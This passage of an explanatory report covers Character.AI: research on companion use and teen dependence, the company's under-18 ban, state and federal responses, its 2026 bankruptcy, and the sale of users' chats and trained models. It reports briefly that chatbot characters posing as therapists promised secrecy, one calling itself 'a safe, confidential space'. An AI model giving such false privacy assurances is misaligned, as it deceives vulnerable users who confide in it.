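None of this shows that companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy. Suppose a student moves to a new city, loses touch with her friends and starts talking to a character for three hours a night. A survey would record heavy companionship use and low well-being. The chats may have kept her from meeting new people, the move may have caused both the chats and the unhappiness, or the chats may have made a bad year more bearable. Her survey answers could be the same in all three cases, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

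*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being at the follow-up, after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use. They did find indirect links. People who used the app intensively tended to keep doing so, and that continued use was associated with lower well-being. The combined effect was tiny, at 0.03 of a standard deviation.

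Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and this accounted for most of the link between continued use and low well-being. That fits the idea that chatbots displace friends. However, the team asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so isolation may have led to the chats instead. The 63% dropout rate is another weakness, particularly because intensive users were less likely to return. The team corrected for this statistically, but such corrections may not remove all the bias.

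Neither study included anyone under 18. Suicide is also far too rare for researchers to learn anything about its causes from a survey of about a thousand people. The best academic work on Character.AI therefore provides no evidence about the harm that the bereaved families alleged.

### What teenagers wrote

The main evidence from teenagers is what they posted on Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 18.9% of the posts the writer was frustrated at being unable to stop, in 13.5% the writer felt attached to a character, and in 12.6% the writer put the app before everything else. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others described skipping classes, losing sleep and no longer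 answering friends.

The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", which favored people worried about their use, so these percentages do not show how common dependence is among teenagers who use the app. The posts do show how dependence feels to those who report it, and that some had gone to the app in serious trouble. In 12.3% of the posts, the writers used it to cope with stress or distress, and one who had dropped out of school at 15 credited it with changing everything.

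A larger study by some of the same researchers, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), covered several chatbots. It analysed 3,930 posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. The people posting described comfort, a chance to explore their identity and practice for real relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. Knowing that the AI was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief, much as the LaMDA paper had warned.

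### What the company changed

In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for under-18s, with tighter filters on their messages and the characters' replies. In March 2025 it added a weekly email that told parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters. The email did not include the chats, and it went out only if the teenager entered a parent's email address. ParentsTogether Action found that the sign-up process did not include this option.

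Both tests with children's accounts took place after the new model launched, so they also tested that model, which did badly. The model also couldn't protect a child who had entered an adult's date of birth. As of August 2025, the company still accepted the ages users gave without checking them.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first, and less as the date approached (Fortune, 2025). In its announcement, summarised by MLex (2025), the company mentioned questions from regulators and an "evolving landscape around AI and teens".

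The ban depends on age assurance, the methods a company uses to estimate or verify a user's age. Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Any such estimate lets some teenagers through and forces some adults to prove their age, usually by giving a company a selfie or an identity document. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban but had questions about the checks. It is hard for outsiders to tell how many minors still get through. The ban also did nothing about the characters themselves, and CNN found school-shooter characters on the site in March 2026, four months after the ban took effect.

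Character.AI gave teenagers other things to do with the characters, including videos and Stories, in which the user picks characters and a genre, then steers the plot by choosing between options. This removes the free-form, private conversation with a single persona that the Reddit posts describe people becoming attached to, and that most of the teenagers came for.

Fortune (2026) reported that lawyers for the families worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect teenagers who had come to depend on the app. The Reddit posts, which all date from before the ban, suggest that the worry was reasonable. In 22 of the 318 posts, the writers were upset about updates that removed or restricted characters, and some wrote as if in mourning. Six described trying similar sites, where the safeguards may be worse. But Namvarpour and colleagues also found that frustration with restrictions was one reason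 teenagers quit. Adults may now be cut off too, because the company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

In its October 2025 announcement, Character.AI also promised to set up and fund an AI Safety Lab, an independent non-profit working on safety in AI entertainment, according to K-12 Dive. It is unclear whether the lab ever began work, and Character.AI is now bankrupt.

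### What governments did

Garcia and one of the Texas mothers spoke at the Senate hearing on 16 September 2025. At the same hearing, Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, testified that seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. This weakens any safeguard that relies on parents, such as the weekly email.

Five days before the hearing, the FTC had ordered Character.AI and six other companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company, to explain how they measured and limited harm to children. The agency used its power to study an industry, which can lead to a public report or to enforcement but does not involve accusing anyone of breaking the law.

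California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to do the following:

- Tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- Maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.
- Remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
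- Take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images, and encouragement to engage in explicit conduct, from those minors.
- Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027, including how often they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Markup reported that business groups had opposed that right while the bill was before the legislature, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had argued that the draft "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny". The crisis procedures address a failure that reporters had documented. The reminders look weaker, since the teenagers in the Reddit studies mostly knew they were talking to an AI. The law requires less than Character.AI's own ban, because it does not bar minors from companion chat or make companies check ages.

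The GUARD Act would do both nationally. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI announced its ban. It does not appear to have become law. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them covering chatbots, but they conflict with a House-passed package that several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

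States have meanwhile stepped in, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that bans and age verification have already proved ineffective for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. Bans do take something away from children who benefit from chatbots, and the studies above give some support for this concern. But Character.AI tried filters and parental reports for most of a year before its ban, and tests from that period produced the worst evidence against the company.

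Google, which the families had sued over Character.AI, has been helping to write some of the state laws. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Google was also pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies wanted rules exempting some of their key products.

In October 2025, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, formally demanded that Character.AI explain how it protected children. eSafety also publishes a guide to the app for parents. In November 2024, the British regulator Ofcom responded to the Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey characters by warning companies that the Online Safety Act can cover chatbots that users create and share.

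## Why did the company go bankrupt, and what happens to users' chats?

Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive, blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On 13 October 2026, the day after the company filed, he gave the court a sworn declaration with the first dollar figures for what the app cost and earned. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarised the declaration. Adams, who succeeded a chief executive hired away by Disney, is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the firm the company wanted as its financial adviser in the bankruptcy. Because he was asking a judge to approve a fast sale, his explanations deserve less trust than his figures, which creditors can check.

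### What an hour of chat cost

The company spent $13.8 million a month on compute in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, roughly half the 2024 rate. But it had spent about $166 million on compute in 2024 even though it announced that year that it had made its replies 33 times cheaper to serve.

Revenue was much smaller. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. At the list price of $9.99, the August figure implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 2% of the 12 million monthly users Adams reported. The company started showing advertisements in mid-2025, and monthly revenue from them grew from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026.

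These are the approximate accounts for August 2026. The compute and salary figures are monthly averages for January to August, calculated from totals that *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026) also reported. The figure for other costs is the remainder.

| Item | Amount in the month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million |
| Advertising | $2.5 million |
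| Compute | about $7 million |
| Salaries | about $2.5 million |
| Other costs | about $4 million to $5 million |
| Operating loss | $8 million to $9 million |

Adams wrote that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. For 12 million people, that is about 720 million hours in a 30-day month. Per hour of use, $7 million of compute works out to about 1 cent and $5.3 million of revenue to about 0.7 cents.

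That estimate of hours is probably too high, because it assumes that every monthly user opens the app every day. If only a third did so on a typical day, an hour of chat would cost about 2.9 cents and bring in 2.2 cents. However many hours people spent chatting, revenue covered only about three-quarters of the compute bill. The company lost money on the average user, and Shazeer had joked in 2023 about losing money on every one.

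The user numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. Adams did not date his averages, so they may come from before or after the company closed open-ended chat to minors. State attorneys general put monthly users at more than 20 million in a notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company listed about 163 million current and past users in another filing. That total does not measure monthly use, but it gives some idea of how many people had tried the app and left.

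### Why nobody covered the losses

Running costs are the explanation for the bankruptcy supported by the most figures. In August, the company's costs other than compute exceeded its revenue by $1 million to $2 million, so it would have lost money even if compute had been free.

Legal trouble is harder to measure. Accounts of the declaration give figures for compute, salaries and revenue but none for legal fees or settlements, and insurers repaid the company for some of the settlements. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable without them. The table supports this. If legal bills had made up every dollar of "other costs", removing them would still have left a loss of about $4 million a month. (Settlements that the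 company recorded outside its operating costs would not show up there.)

The lawsuits probably did more damage by frightening investors. Many startups survive losses of $8 million a month because investors expect them to grow. Character.AI's revenue had nearly doubled since December 2025, when it was $2.8 million, while its compute costs had fallen. The company still had about $59.4 million in the bank (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), enough for seven months at August's rate of loss. But dozens of states were watching the company and more families might sue it. Rijo reported that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. The Google deal may also have hurt, because it bought out the earlier investors, who would otherwise have had a stake to protect.

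Of the possible causes of the bankruptcy, the end of open-ended chat for teenagers has the least evidence. Adams described months of work on the restrictions from October 2025, but there is no public figure for how many users or how much income the company lost because of them. Revenue has grown since December, after the ban took effect. Teenagers might have added to that growth, particularly through advertising, but they would also have increased compute costs.

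The company tried to close the gap by cutting staff, selling in-app extras, showing more ads and limiting free use. It also moved people to cheaper models, which Landymore described as "lobotomized". These measures would have made the product worse for the users it needed to keep, although the revenue figures don't show that they left.

Koebler and Landymore both go further than the evidence when they treat the bankruptcy as a warning about the economics of AI in general. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices from January to March 2026, over twelve times their total for the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). At its August rate, Character.AI would have earned about $16 million a quarter. So people do pay for such apps, but Character.AI was bad at getting them to pay, despite having one of the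 largest audiences. Revenue alone doesn't show whether its competitors earn enough to cover their own compute.

### Disney's licence

In 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop using Disney's copyrighted characters without permission. A year later, Disney rescued the company, or at least its staff.

On 18 September 2026 the two companies signed a transition services agreement with exclusivity and prepayment terms, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney also hired the chief executive before the bankruptcy filing. The declaration does not name him, but Karandeep Anand had held the post since 2025. Of the 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs at Disney. By 13 October, 18 remained on the payroll, including six on the safety team, and the company expected only eight to stay through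 the case.

Disney then offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims the company might have pursued. The proposed terms also included a release from claims "dating back to the beginning of time", according to *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026). Lawyers often use that wording to make sure a release covers everything.

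The arrangement resembles the Google deal, but for much less money. Both buyers took a non-exclusive licence and most of the people they wanted, without taking on the app, its users or responsibility for running it. In 2026, however, hardly any staff remained to continue the product, and the company told the court it would probably shut down after the sale unless another buyer wanted the platform.

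### The auction

Disney's offer was a stalking horse bid, an opening offer that a bankrupt company agrees with one buyer before an auction. It sets a minimum price that other bidders can try to beat. Disney's bid covered only the licence and the claims, so the court allowed the company to choose a second stalking horse bidder for everything else.

Character.AI chose an opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was incorporated in Delaware on 13 November 2026, the day before the company named it as the bidder. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. The company wanted to keep the backer's identity secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Judge Brendan Shannon approved the bid on condition that the backer be named, and that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

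Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million in "cash and other valuable consideration", according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The remaining $7 million or so may be liabilities that the buyer will take over, as in its opening bid. The buyer gets the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models, and intends to keep the platform running. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million. Immersive Holdings is the backup buyer if the Smirks and Pangs deal falls through.

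The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, compared with the $2.5 billion valuation implied by the Google deal just over two years earlier.

### Who may have the chats

The proposed sale would transfer user accounts and conversations along with the platform. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia object to that transfer and oppose the sale on its current terms. Texas, the first state to investigate Character.AI, is not on the list in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The coalition counts more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered as belonging to minors. The records include chat histories linked to user profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

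The chats are unusually revealing. Users, including minors, shared personal thoughts with characters posing as therapists, and at least one of these characters promised to keep them secret. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, quoted a chatbot that called itself "a safe, confidential space" after a user asked whether the chat was private.

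The attorneys general say Character.AI promised users that it would never sell their data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The US Trustee called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought parts of it suggested the company could sell at least some chats. Online privacy policies commonly contain both a promise not to sell personal data and a clause allowing its transfer to whoever buys the business.

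Bankruptcy law's privacy rule does not block a sale of personal data that is consistent with the company's policy. If the sale is not consistent with the policy, the judge can approve it only after a consumer privacy ombudsman, who is an independent reviewer, is appointed and a hearing is held. The judge must also weigh the circumstances and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws. States enforce many of those laws, which gives them a way to challenge the sale.

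Selling users' data despite a privacy promise raises money for creditors but harms users. Gotberg (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that users with a broken privacy promise and creditors with an unpaid debt both have claims on the company, and that these claims have equal priority.

Back in October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. The company's template contract contained none of them, Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November did include statements from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and minors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, noticed that those statements lapse when the sale closes. The contract also depends on a court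 order that does the following:

- Lets the chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent".
- Protects the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale.
- Places no duties on the buyer that it has not accepted.

Anyone harmed before the sale would therefore have to claim against what remains of the old company or against another party, such as Google. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

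The company answered on 2 December that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the data was moving so that people could keep their accounts, characters and conversations. That is reasonable, since adults who have spent years talking to a character would be upset to lose it, and a platform without its users' histories would be worth much less. But it doesn't explain why the buyer can't ask users first. The new owner could move each account when its user agrees, a step the contract was written to avoid.

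The company also said it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs. If the final terms include this exclusion, the states will have won much of what they wanted. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. Until late 2025 the app allegedly accepted any birth date, so a 14-year-old who had claimed to be 20 and stopped using the app before the age checks began could still be in the database as an adult. The company also didn't say in the announcement whether it would delete the accounts it keeps.

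### What stays in a trained model

Even if a teenager's chats are excluded from the sale, models trained on them may not be. In its training disclosure, Character.AI says it uses people's interactions to train its models. Training on a chat slightly adjusts the model's parameters. The finished model contains those numbers rather than a file of chats, so deleting the chats from a database afterwards does not change the model.

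One conversation usually has a tiny effect on a model trained on it. But a model can memorise unusual or repeated passages, such as a name next to an address, and someone who types the right opening words may get the rest back. Jones (2026) makes this argument in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, and also argues that even a model that reveals nothing about a child may still be better, and worth more, because the company trained it on data it had no right to use.

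The surest remedy is to retrain the models without the disputed chats. This would be expensive for a model built from scratch, but should cost less where Character.AI adapted another developer's open model, since the new owner could start from the original and repeat only the later training. The company may know which models are affected, because according to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

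On 20 November the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, citing orders from the FTC. One, in 2022, required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's weight-loss programme Kurbo to destroy data collected from under-13s and any models or algorithms built with it. Another required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy models built from biometric data, such as the measurements used to recognise a face.

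These orders show that regulators can order companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. They are weaker as precedents for this case because both came from settlements with the FTC, so neither company fought the remedy in court. The Kurbo order also concerned children under 13, while many of Character.AI's 2.1 million minors are probably older. More importantly, nobody has yet established that Character.AI trained on data unlawfully. Kentucky alleges that the company repurposed users' data to fine-tune its model and hid how it used children's data, but that case is undecided.

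Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. At August's rate of loss, each month of delay would cost about a third of the cash that Smirks and Pangs has offered, although the company now has far fewer people to pay. A narrower order could let the platform be sold and hold back only the disputed models, but the new owner would then need other models to run the characters.

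The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as the privacy ombudsman on 18 November, and Oregon's attorney general announced the appointment that day in a release, *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). As of early December, none of Thomson's findings appear to be public. The hearing on both sales is due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month. If Shannon adds privacy conditions that Smirks and Pangs refuses, the buyer could presumably withdraw, and Immersive Holdings would be next in line for the platform.
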